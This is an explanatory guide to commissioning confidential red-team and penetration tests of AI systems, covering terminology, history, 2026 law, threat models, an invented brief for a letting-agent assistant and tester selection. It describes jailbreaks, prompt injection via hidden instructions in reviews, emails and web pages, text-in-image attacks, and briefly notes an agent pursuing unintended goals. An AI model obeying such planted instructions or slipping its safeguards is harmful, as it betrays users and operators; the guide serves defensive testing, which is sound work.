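# Confidential Red Teaming and Penetration Testing of AI Systems by Expert Teams

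## What a confidential expert test is and how it differs from routine testing

In a confidential expert test of an AI system, an organisation that builds or uses the system asks a small team of specialists to try to make it misbehave, break into it or steal from it, in order to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. An agreement keeps some or all of the work secret. The organisation is the *host*, and the specialists are the *test team*, whether they work for the host or come from outside.

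Such tests take two main forms. *Red teaming* means imitating an adversary, such as a fraudster or a foreign intelligence service, to find out what that adversary could achieve. A *penetration test* is a narrower, authorised and time-limited attempt to break into a defined system and document the weaknesses used. People in computer security use these terms fairly consistently, but people in AI do not. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* applies "red teaming" to work by a company's own staff, by outsiders and by other AI models that generate attacks automatically. *AI Red Teaming*, a paper from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, limits the term to work by third parties, which excludes the company's own staff. A buyer who is told that a model was red-teamed therefore learns little without also knowing who attacked it and what they targeted.

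An *AI model* is the trained network by itself. Its *model weights* are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them has the model. An *AI system* is the model plus the software, data, tools and filters around it. For instance, a shop's chatbot might combine a rented model with the shop's order records and a filter for rude language. An *agent* is a system that takes actions, such as browsing or running code, with little human direction.

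*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. They include refusals trained into the model, monitoring, account bans, and *classifiers*, separate models that read inputs or outputs and flag or block the harmful ones. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, if a library forbids its chatbot to give away the endings of detective novels, a reader might jailbreak it by asking for the murderer's letter of apology to the victim's family, which the chatbot writes and signs with the murderer's name. A *universal jailbreak* works across many forbidden requests. In this example, it would be a wording that got the chatbot to do anything the library had forbidden.

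*Prompt injection* hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system acts against its user or operator. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a café's reviews, and one review contains an instruction for any AI reading it to praise the banana bread. The assistant follows that instruction in its summary. The user is the victim here, whereas the user in the library example was the attacker.

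### From war games to AI models

The name "red team" comes from American military simulations during the Cold War, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team played the home side, according to a 2023 account by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Computer security specialists adopted both the idea and the colours. In the 1990s, organisations hired elite "tiger teams" to attack their defences. According to AVID's *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, after the attacks of September 2001 the CIA set up a "Red Cell", and organisations moved from isolated penetration tests to wider exercises that included physical security and the deception of staff.

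OpenAI first brought in an external red team in February 2022, before it released DALL-E 2, a system that makes pictures from written descriptions. It invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI initially gave access to only about 400 people. The company's own account, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), reports that red teamers also found a way past DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit images, which OpenAI strengthened before deployment. It adds that OpenAI has used outside testers for its frontier models ever since. A later team found the speech version of GPT-4o unintentionally imitating the user's voice. OpenAI publishes some of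 these findings in *system cards*, documents that a developer releases with a model to describe its abilities, risks and tests.

The term "red teaming" spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, helped by a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI officially defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", often carried out in a controlled environment and together with the developer. The flaws it listed ranged from discriminatory outputs to the risk of misuse, so the definition covers most chatbot testing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

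The US testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 the centre, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not say how many of these tested safeguards by attacking them and how many measured ability. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

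Other governments have their own institutes. Ten members, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, make up a network that now focuses on the science of measurement. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

### Six kinds of test

Most AI testing does not resemble an attack by experts. CISA treats red teaming as one part of the much larger practice of testing and evaluation, which software engineers have carried out for more than four decades. The table compares six common kinds of test as hosts usually run them.

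| Kind of test | What question does it answer? | Who does it? | What do they know of the defences? | Who learns the result? | What does a pass mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | How does the model score on a fixed set of tasks? | The host or any outside evaluator; software marks the answers | Usually nothing, and it makes no difference to the questions | Often everyone | The model did well on these questions, perhaps because it met similar ones in training |
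| Routine stress test | Does the system cope with bad inputs and odd conditions that its builders foresaw? | The host's engineers, often at every new version | A great deal, since colleagues built them | The host | The foreseen failures did not occur |
| Capability evaluation | What can the model do when someone works to get the most out of it? | The host, specialist firms or government institutes | Varies; testers may get a model without safeguards | The host, sometimes a government, sometimes the public in summary | For a dangerous ability: testers could not bring it out |
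| Public bug bounty | Can anyone find a flaw worth paying for? | Whoever accepts the published rules | What is public | The host first, others perhaps after repair | Nobody has reported a qualifying flaw yet |
| Red teaming | What could a particular adversary achieve? | A small expert team, internal or external | Whatever the host agrees to show, from nothing to everything | The host; the public gets a summary at most | This team did not reach its goal with this access and this much time |
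| Penetration test | Can someone break into this defined system, and through which weaknesses? | Authorised security specialists | Whatever the host agrees to show | The host, sometimes its customers or regulators | The testers found no way in, within the agreed scope and dates |

The rows overlap because many benchmarks are capability evaluations that a machine can mark. A recent example is DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026 with the US government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its purpose as helping agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

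Benchmarks are easy to repeat and let a host compare this month's model with last month's, which red teams do badly, but they have well-known defects. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators, warns that leading models may all score too high for the results to distinguish them, that a model may have seen the questions in training, and that automatic marking can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score. The guide excludes red teaming as a different activity that involves "adversarial probing". A human attacker changes the question after a refusal, whereas a benchmark asks the same questions whatever the model answers.

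Capability evaluation is the type of testing most often confused with red teaming. A capability evaluation measures what a model could do for a criminal without safeguards, while a red team attacking the safeguards tests whether the criminal would get past them. A host can fail one and pass the other. A second article from CSET, written in 2025 after a workshop of academics, officials and company staff, criticizes the use of the two terms interchangeably. It suggests always testing an unguarded version of the model alongside the guarded one and comparing the results to see what the safeguards contribute, which is sensible at least for tests of safeguards.

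According to CSET's 2023 article, typing clever prompts into a chatbot is also more like stress testing than like the work of cyber red teams. That seems right when the testers have no *threat model*, meaning a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Someone trying to get a chatbot to swear may find something useful, but is not imitating a particular attacker. A red team with a threat model follows the route its adversary would take, which may be an *exploit chain*, a series of weaknesses used in sequence to reach a goal that none of them gives alone. A penetration test can also follow a chain, but only inside the system named in the contract. Before either kind of test, the host and testers agree in writing on the *rules of engagement*, which cover what the testers may attack, by what means, when they must stop and whom they tell.

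Automated testing still needs experts. Software can run thousands of attacks, but CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* points out that it cannot determine which kinds of failure are worth looking for, and that what counts as harm is often a matter of judgement. At the public exercise it describes, judges spent an entire weekend assessing each submitted report by hand. Public exercises can also serve purposes that a confidential test by a few specialists does not. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) values participation because it makes people aware of how generative AI fails and puts communities' own concerns at the centre.

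Buyers most often make mistakes about the last column of the table. A red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, and according to CSET's workshop article, people still treat the result as a guarantee. The choice of method also limits what a team can find. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank that hires people to break in. Lockpicks are useful for testing the doors but awkward to carry when trying to talk past the staff. If the bank's real weakness is its staff, a team with lockpicks may well miss it and report no weaknesses.

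### Three kinds of secrecy

The word "confidential" covers three arrangements that have little to do with one another.

One purpose of confidentiality is to protect the host's secrets once testers have seen them. Testers may work on an unreleased model, read how the classifiers operate, or use a *helpful-only model*, which the developer has trained to answer every request. According to NIST's announcement, developers frequently give government evaluators models with reduced or removed safeguards. A leak of any of this would help competitors or attackers, so a thorough test requires a confidentiality agreement. Testers' *access level* is how much they may see or change, and it ranges from outputs only (*black-box*) to full internals (*white-box*). A host that finds the risk too great may use only its own people, and Ahmad and colleagues give intellectual property as one reason for doing so.

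Another arrangement, for which the case is more mixed, keeps the findings from the public. CSET's workshop article accepts that companies have proprietary data to protect and that a detailed account of how a company looks for vulnerabilities may itself be a security problem. But the same confidentiality also hides results that are merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which kind a company is withholding.

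The US government has recently become less open about its AI testing. Its testing centre, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that CAISSI staff now answer informally to a White House office, an arrangement that has raised doubts about their independence. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that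 had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

Government testers can publish a damaging result without such trouble. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*).

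Finally, a host can hide a test from its own security staff and tell only a few managers. The staff then face the attack as they would a real one, and the managers learn whether anyone notices it.

Any of these can occur without the others. A bug bounty may give outsiders no secret information but still require them to keep quiet about a flaw until the host has fixed it. A team may sign a strict confidentiality agreement about the model but remain free to publish its conclusions, and the host's security staff may have known the test dates all along. When a host describes a test as confidential, it is useful to ask what information was withheld and from whom.

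### How AI differs from ordinary software

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, whereas a model learns its behaviour from data. A model also takes in raw text or images, while older programs took structured fields. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) write that these differences give attackers new methods: malicious prompts, visual patterns that make a model misread a scene, and corrupted training data. All three work at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

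The first practical difference for a test team is that results vary by chance. A chatbot usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same input can give a refusal now and a full answer a minute later. If an attack works 1% of the time and the tries are independent, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries it 500 times has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal, is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

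Failures in AI models are also hard to trace. In ordinary software, an engineer can usually find the specific mistake, such as a badly set permission, because people wrote the code for people to read. A model may contain no such isolated mistake. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note that a failure may come from particular pieces of data whose effect appears only much later, and that researchers still understand models mostly by observing their inputs and outputs. They concede that closed commercial software can be nearly as opaque to an outsider.

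A small code change fixes many ordinary software vulnerabilities, but some weaknesses of AI systems have no complete repair. The standard example is the adversarial image, which someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers have studied the problem for more than a decade and made little progress on robustness. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it also cannot recall the copies if a tester later finds a flaw.

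This is a difference of degree. Sinha and colleagues point to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors with no general fix, and to the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks and is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder to carry out and adding other layers of defence. A host that commissions an AI test should expect much of its repair list to consist of similar measures.

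Some specialists go further and argue that AI differs in kind from ordinary software. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bounty programmes, because habits from computer security might impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest way in, regardless of which department is responsible for it. The reply is persuasive as advice on whom to hire, because a team that knows only models will miss an unsecured database beside them. It is less persuasive for harms that involve no break-in, such as a chatbot damaging a user's mental health. Sinha and colleagues partly concede this when they tell security teams to consult psychologists about such harms, and chemists or virologists about weapons.

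### What the published papers cover

AI red teamers and cyber red teamers seem to have had little contact, judging by what they publish. Sinha and colleagues chart the results of a review that largely the same researchers did for the Software Engineering Institute. The review covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, and sorted them by which stages of an engagement each one mentions.

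All of the AI papers, and none of the cyber papers, describe an attack on an AI component. None of the AI papers reports pre-engagement work (agreeing on goals, scope and rules with the host), scanning (mapping the target), vulnerability analysis (identifying the weaknesses worth attacking) or the exploitation of ordinary software. The cyber papers cover the other stages of an engagement more fully.

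*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that the institute's review found a narrow focus on jailbreaks and similar attacks, little threat modelling and inconsistent measures of success. Walsh and colleagues repeat the review's criticisms that AI red teams attack the model instead of the system and seldom connect their findings to real-world harm. Both works restate the same review, so neither independently confirms its findings. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, provides better support, as it also finds that research on methods has concentrated on the models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) accordingly proposes red teaming both the model and the whole system over its entire life.

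A wargame that Walsh and colleagues ran suggests what the narrower approach misses. One side defended a drone swarm that guarded a base under a single human operator, and the other planned attacks with incomplete knowledge of the design. The attackers came up with 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least in part. Several of the 21 targeted the batteries, the radio links or the operator's attention rather than an AI model. The wargame was a planning exercise, not a live test, and the researchers concluded that only practical red teaming could settle the outcome of at least one attack.

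The count of papers is seriously limited because it leaves out unpublished practice. A company's well-drafted scope document is usually not publishable in the way a researcher's new attack is. CSET's workshop article criticizes how little outsiders can see of red teaming in private companies. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) allows that industry may be doing effective work in private, though it argues that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Sinha and several co-authors also work for an institute with a long record in computer security, and they argue that AI testers should adopt that field's methods.

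The zeros do not fit at least one company's account, which describes pre-engagement work under another name. Ahmad and colleagues describe how, before testing begins, OpenAI picks testers to suit its threat models, decides which version of a model they will see and writes their instructions.

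## Setting the purpose, the target and the attacker to imitate

Before a host looks for testers, it should decide how it will use their results. Usually someone is waiting to decide whether to release a product, whether to sign a contract, whether the company has met a legal duty, or whether a repair has worked. Each decision needs a different test. A release decision calls for a test of the version that customers will get, early enough for a bad result to delay the release. A customer deciding whether to buy will want the product tested as its own staff will set it up, by testers who do not depend on the seller. For a legal duty, the written record matters almost as much as the attack, because a regulator may ask for it. A repair needs the narrowest test, which repeats the old attack and then tries variations, because a developer can block one wording and leave the weakness in place.

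It helps to write the purpose as a claim that the testers could prove wrong, such as "A stranger who can only send email to a user cannot get the assistant to forward that user's messages." A single successful attack would refute this claim and show the host what to repair. "Our assistant is secure" is too vague to test this way. If nobody can name a result that would change the decision, the test is probably not worth paying for.

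### What the law requires in late 2026

Few hosts are legally required to commission an expert attack on an AI system. The main requirements apply to developers of the most powerful models, and even they can often use their own staff.

The clearest duty is in Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. It does not require outside testers. The duty took effect in August 2025, and under the original timetable the European Commission could fine providers from August 2026.

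Providers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The law firm Sidley explains that signing is optional and that the code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which also covers the protection of model weights, asks for more outside evaluation than the Act does. Under the July 2025 text, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators examine a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been assessed or the provider searched early and found nobody suitable. A provider that does not sign must show compliance some other way.

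California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to hire any. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York has also legislated on frontier models, but the state laws may not last in their present form. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

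Federal testing is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to design the framework, which the White House has not published. Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. It focuses mostly on what a model can do for a hacker, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified benchmark of cyber ability. This is a capability evaluation, which a model can go through without anyone attacking its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that only selected companies would know the framework's details, so other hosts cannot copy its methods.

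The US testing centre's agreements with developers are voluntary too. The May 2026 agreements cover models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Voluntary work can still lead to fixes. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reports that both companies made concrete security improvements as a result of the centre's research with Britain's AI Security Institute.

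SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since made further promises to the White House. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An audit may also involve only checking records, with no attack.

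The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is broader and looser. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are absent. Developers commit to supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds a second qualifier, "as appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Call lacks teeth. That is fair on outside testing, since a developer could turn away every outside tester and argue that it had kept its word. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository,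 which could include red-teaming protocols. If it does, it would help hosts who have never written a brief.

A company that builds an assistant on a rented model will usually fall outside all of these rules, but other laws may still apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, lists regular testing of security measures among the appropriate steps for protecting personal data. The company's contracts with its customers may be stricter than any of these laws. A host that tests to meet a legal duty should have a lawyer check the current text before anyone writes the brief, because several of these rules are less than two years old.

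### Writing the threat model

Once the host knows what it has to decide, it can choose an attacker to imitate. A useful threat model covers who the attacker is, what they want, what resources they have, what access they start with and what harm follows if they succeed. For example, "A fraudster with a few days and no special skills, who can send email to our customers, wants copies of their identity documents" covers nearly all of this, and a test team could start work from it. "Hackers might attack our chatbot" is too vague because it leaves out almost all of these details.

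Sinha and colleagues advise making the threat model as specific as possible and keeping to it. They recommend basing the attacker's profile on evidence, such as reports of real attacks and the system's own logs, and updating it often. The host chooses which attackers to imitate and ranks them by importance, and the test team advises from experience. Sinha and colleagues allow for speculative attackers, who may be the right choice for a researcher looking for new methods. But a red team is expensive, so most hosts should use it to imitate attackers who are both likely and dangerous.

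They also repeat the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores whether the attacker could have found the same material through a web search. The line about harm in a threat model guards against this mistake, because the team has to state what the attacker gains that isn't easily available elsewhere.

The attacker's budget matters because no defence stops every attacker. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the practical aim of security as making an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. If a stolen mailbox earns a fraudster €200, an attack that takes an hour is profitable, but one that takes a specialist three weeks is not. A foreign intelligence service that wanted one particular mailbox would pay for the three weeks. A test showing that the attack takes three weeks could therefore reassure a host worried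 about fraudsters but alarm one worried about spies.

Starting access changes the test just as much. A stranger on the internet, a paying customer and an employee with a password each begin at a different point, and testing all three costs more than testing one. (How much the testers themselves may see is a separate question, since a host can show them the internals to save time while they imitate a stranger.)

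Some threat models have no malicious attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues' team at Microsoft also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, such as a person in distress who confides in a chatbot. An agent can itself be the adversary if it pursues something its developer did not intend. Sinha and colleagues compare that case to an employee who turns against an employer, which security teams already know how to model.

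Once the host has written down the attacker and the harm, the target mostly follows. If the attacker wants help with a crime that the model would normally refuse, the target is the model and its safeguards. If the attacker wants a customer's private messages, the target is the product, because the messages are in the software around the model. If the attacker wants to copy the model weights, the target is the infrastructure, meaning the computers that store the weights and the people who have the passwords. A host that chooses the target first may pay for a good test of something its most likely attacker would never attack.

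### How Microsoft describes a target

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each finding under five headings:

- the system under test
- the actor whom the team imitates
- the tactics, techniques and procedures, meaning the stages and methods of the attack
- the weakness that made it possible
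- the impact

Their example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer who emails the user hidden instructions. The technique is prompt injection, and the weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the text they are reading. The hidden instructions make the assistant show the user a malicious link, and the impact depends on what the link does, such as installing harmful software.

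Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with impact, although it comes last in this scheme, and working backwards through the routes an adversary might take. In their experience, this makes a test more likely to produce findings tied to real risks. The same model may help one customer write short stories and another summarise patient records, and only the second use puts medical data at risk.

They also ask what the system can do, since this rules out some tests. A small model may be unable to read a disguised instruction that a larger one would decode and obey, so trying such instructions on it would waste time. The scheme has no separate heading for the attacker's budget, and a host that uses the scheme should add one.

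The study's best-known finding is that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. The sophisticated attacks are *gradient-based* methods, which use the model's internal numbers to calculate the input most likely to produce a chosen output. They need a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. In one operation, a model that accepts text and images usually refused requests for illegal content when the testers typed them, but often complied when the same words were in an image. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite Apruzzese and colleagues (2022), who examined 100 web pages that may have been altered to fool a filter for phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords). The attackers had mostly used simple tricks such as cropping images or stretching logos.

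This is what a busy team concluded from experience, not the result of a controlled comparison. The study does not report how often each kind of attack succeeded, and a team that mostly uses simple methods will mostly see simple methods work. The study is also from 2025 and covers products released earlier. Sinha and colleagues wrote later that year that AI tools were lowering the skill needed for cyberattacks, so some attackers may now be capable of complicated attacks they could not have managed in 2024. The advice to try the simple attacks first still seems right, because anyone can use them. A host that fears a government or a rich criminal group should also pay for testing with the complicated ones.

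Bullwinkel and colleagues make a stronger case for looking beyond the model. They tested a service that used AI to process video and found a serious flaw in an outdated piece of ordinary video software, through which an attacker might have reached the company's internal resources. Sending prompts to the model would not have revealed this flaw. The service's operators updated the component and isolated it from the network.

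### One discipline or two?

People disagree about whether AI differs in kind from ordinary software, and therefore about whether AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming or a separate discipline.

Sinha and colleagues think AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming. Their best argument is that secure components can form an insecure system, while the right controls can keep a system secure despite an insecure component. A team that examines only the model cannot detect the first problem and will raise a false alarm in the second case. Microsoft's video service illustrates this. They add that cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices, each of which also seemed new at the time. It has working procedures for agreeing on rules and disclosing flaws, and extending these should take less work than inventing replacements.

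The best evidence for a separate discipline comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues, although they do not argue for one. Cyber red teaming developed to deal with intruders who harm organisations, but much of what Microsoft's team looks for involves no intruder. In one operation the team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying anyone's sex, sent each request 50 times, and labelled the results by hand to check for stereotypes. A security flaw is usually fairly easy to grade, whereas sensible people may disagree about whether a model's answer is harmful at all. Settling such disagreements takes a detailed written policy, and penetration testers have no particular training in it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also think that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone works to extract it, which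 is almost the reverse of how a security team thinks.

Most hosts can use their threat model to decide which skills they need, and no host has to settle the dispute in general. The cyber framework adds good habits to any test, such as clear rules and proper reports, even where it does not help much to define what counts as a failure. Microsoft's team started with security and now also tests for harmful content.

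### A brief for an invented assistant

The following brief is invented, including the company, its product and all the figures. The company sells software to letting agents, who rent out flats for landlords. Its new assistant reads an agent's email, searches the web, and drafts and sends replies. The assistant runs on a model the company rents from a large developer.

On 1 March the product director will decide whether to offer the assistant to all 6,000 customers or keep it with the 300 now trying it.

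**Claim to test.** None of the three attackers below can reach their goal with the resources listed.

| | Identity thief | Payment fraudster | Dishonest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain a tenant's passport scan from an agent's mailbox | Get the assistant to send a tenant the wrong bank details for a deposit | Read another agency's email |
| Resources | Three days, free tools, no expert knowledge of AI | One month, €5,000, some experience of fooling AI systems | Two weeks of a skilled programmer's time |
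| Starting access | Can send email to the agent | Controls a web page that the assistant may open | An ordinary paid account |
| Harm | Identity theft; the agency must report a data breach | The tenant loses the deposit | Many people's private data leaks at once |
| Target | The assistant's handling of email | The assistant's handling of web pages | The ordinary software that keeps customers apart |
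| Proof of success | A planted, fake passport scan reaches an outside address | A reply to a test tenant contains a planted account number | The testers read a message planted in a second test account |

Making the model write forbidden material is out of scope, because the model's developer is responsible for the safeguards against it and none of these attackers needs such material. The developer's computers are also out of scope, because the company has no right to authorise an attack on them. If the testers notice a problem in either area, they report it and go no further.

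**Team and time.** Four testers work for six weeks. One leads the team and knows email fraud, one specialises in prompt injection, and two test web software. In the first week they study the assistant and tell the company where this brief is wrong. They attack for the next three weeks, starting with simple methods. In the fifth week they combine weaknesses and retry attacks that nearly worked. In the sixth they write the report and demonstrate each successful attack to the company's engineers.

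**Record of effort.** The team may divide its time as it likes but must attempt every goal. The report lists the hours spent on each so that the director can tell whether the team missed a goal despite serious effort or barely tried it.

**Use of the result.** If the testers achieve the dishonest customer's goal even once, the director will delay the release until the flaw is fixed, because engineers know how to keep customers' data separate. The other two goals depend on hidden instructions, which no current defence stops completely. If the testers achieve either of these, the director will consider how often the attack worked and what resources it required, and may release the assistant with tighter limits, such as requiring the agent to approve any reply that contains bank details or an attachment.

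## Choosing the testers and their tools

In its brief, the letting-agent company asks for four testers with three different skills but does not say where to find them. A host can use its own staff, hire a specialist firm, work with a government institute, invite individual experts or open the system to the public. The table gives the usual case for each.

| | Skill | Independence | Speed | Cost | What the host can safely show them |
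|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Knows the system well, but may share its builders' assumptions | Low | Can start at once and test every version | Salaries all year round | Almost anything |
| Specialist firm | Strong at attacking; knowledge of the feared harm varies | Moderate, since it would like to be hired again | Weeks to agree a contract | High for each test | Internal details, under contract |
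| Government institute | Strong on weapons and cyberattacks | High towards the host, less so towards its own government | Depends on the institute's priorities | Mostly the host's staff time | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards |
| Invited experts | Deep knowledge of one subject, perhaps no experience of attacking AI | Moderate to high | Weeks to recruit | A fee for each person, and a coordinator | Unreleased models, but few internal details |
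| Public crowd | From beginners to some of the best attackers in the world | High, though prizes steer the effort | Slow to set up, then thousands of attempts a day | Prizes, a platform and judging | Only what the host could bear to see leaked |

The government institutes concentrate on the largest developers, so small companies can usually ignore them. Hosts that can afford it often combine several groups. Ahmad and colleagues suggest having an internal team test first so that it can tell the outside testers where to focus.

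An *invitation-only bounty* is a compromise between a crowd and a hired team. The host picks a limited number of people, has them sign a secrecy agreement and pays for each success that meets its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have used such bounties to look for universal jailbreaks. This format suits subjects such as biological weapons, where a successful attack is itself dangerous and the host does not want thousands of strangers to learn it.

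### Pressure on the testers

Internal teams are easy to call on, but their employer can pressure them. The best evidence comes from *Organization Matters*, which draws on interviews with 17 people in China. Eight worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, and the rest worked for outside testing firms or on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, so the findings apply more to junior testers than to experienced ones.

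Most of the testers joined a project after the developers had finished building, when any serious finding meant expensive rework. One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss was hinting that the team should let the defenders win. Another tested weather-forecasting software, and his team paused the sensors that fed the AI system. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and furious managers ordered the team to stop attacking.

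Both of these men were outsourced testers, so hiring outsiders does not remove the pressure. It probably helps more to have the testers, whether in-house or outsourced, report to someone who is not responsible for the release date, and to give only that person the contractual right to end the test early.

Interviewees also described less obvious ways a test can be weakened. An engineer at an online shop said that her company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. An expert on a government project checked whether a chatbot would produce any of the four to five thousand terms on an official list of forbidden terms. One researcher said that people who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws where the developers expect them.

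These are individual accounts from one country, so the study cannot show how common such pressure is. A host can still ask prospective testers whether a client has ever told them to stop, and what they did.

### The mix of skills

Most tests of AI systems need a team with three kinds of knowledge. The team needs to understand machine learning to know how models fail and whether a failure is a fluke. It needs to understand conventional security because the weakness may be in a database or a badly set permission. It also needs to understand the feared harm, such as fraud, nuclear weapons or self-harm among teenagers.

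Hosts most often overlook testers' knowledge of languages, culture, history, law and ethics. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* cites research finding that most employee testers have limited knowledge of these subjects, and that most testing takes place in English. Such a team could miss a chatbot that complies in Swahili with a request it refuses in English.

The right mix of testers depends on the product. For GPT-4, a text model, OpenAI prioritized testers who knew natural science, cybersecurity and the risks of a model acting autonomously. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misinformation and stereotypes, according to Ahmad and colleagues.

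Subject experts are also needed to judge the answers. A chatbot may produce a fluent recipe for a poison that would not work, and a tester who doesn't know chemistry would report it as dangerous. Dismissing a recipe that does work would be a worse mistake. Ahmad and colleagues expect the problem to grow, since testers need to know more to judge the output of a more capable model.

But experts in a subject may not understand the users. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* worked on an AI therapy product for which psychologists had advised on questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but they often confused or annoyed users who received them from a machine, and the company had to shorten them. A host that fears accidental harm to ordinary users should include some of them in the test, or at least talk to them first.

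### Vetting and security clearance

Vetting has to establish that testers are who they say they are, that they can do the work and that the host can trust them with what they will see. Ability is harder to check than identity or trustworthiness, which vetters can assess through identity checks, references and, for sensitive work, searches for criminal records and links to competitors or foreign governments.

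Performance can vary widely even among testers with good credentials. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) chose ten professionals after asking about their education, certificates and the vulnerabilities they had published. Each spent about ten hours testing a university's computer network, which had no AI system in it. Under the researchers' scoring, which rewarded serious and technically difficult findings, the professionals' scores ranged from 25 to 111 points.

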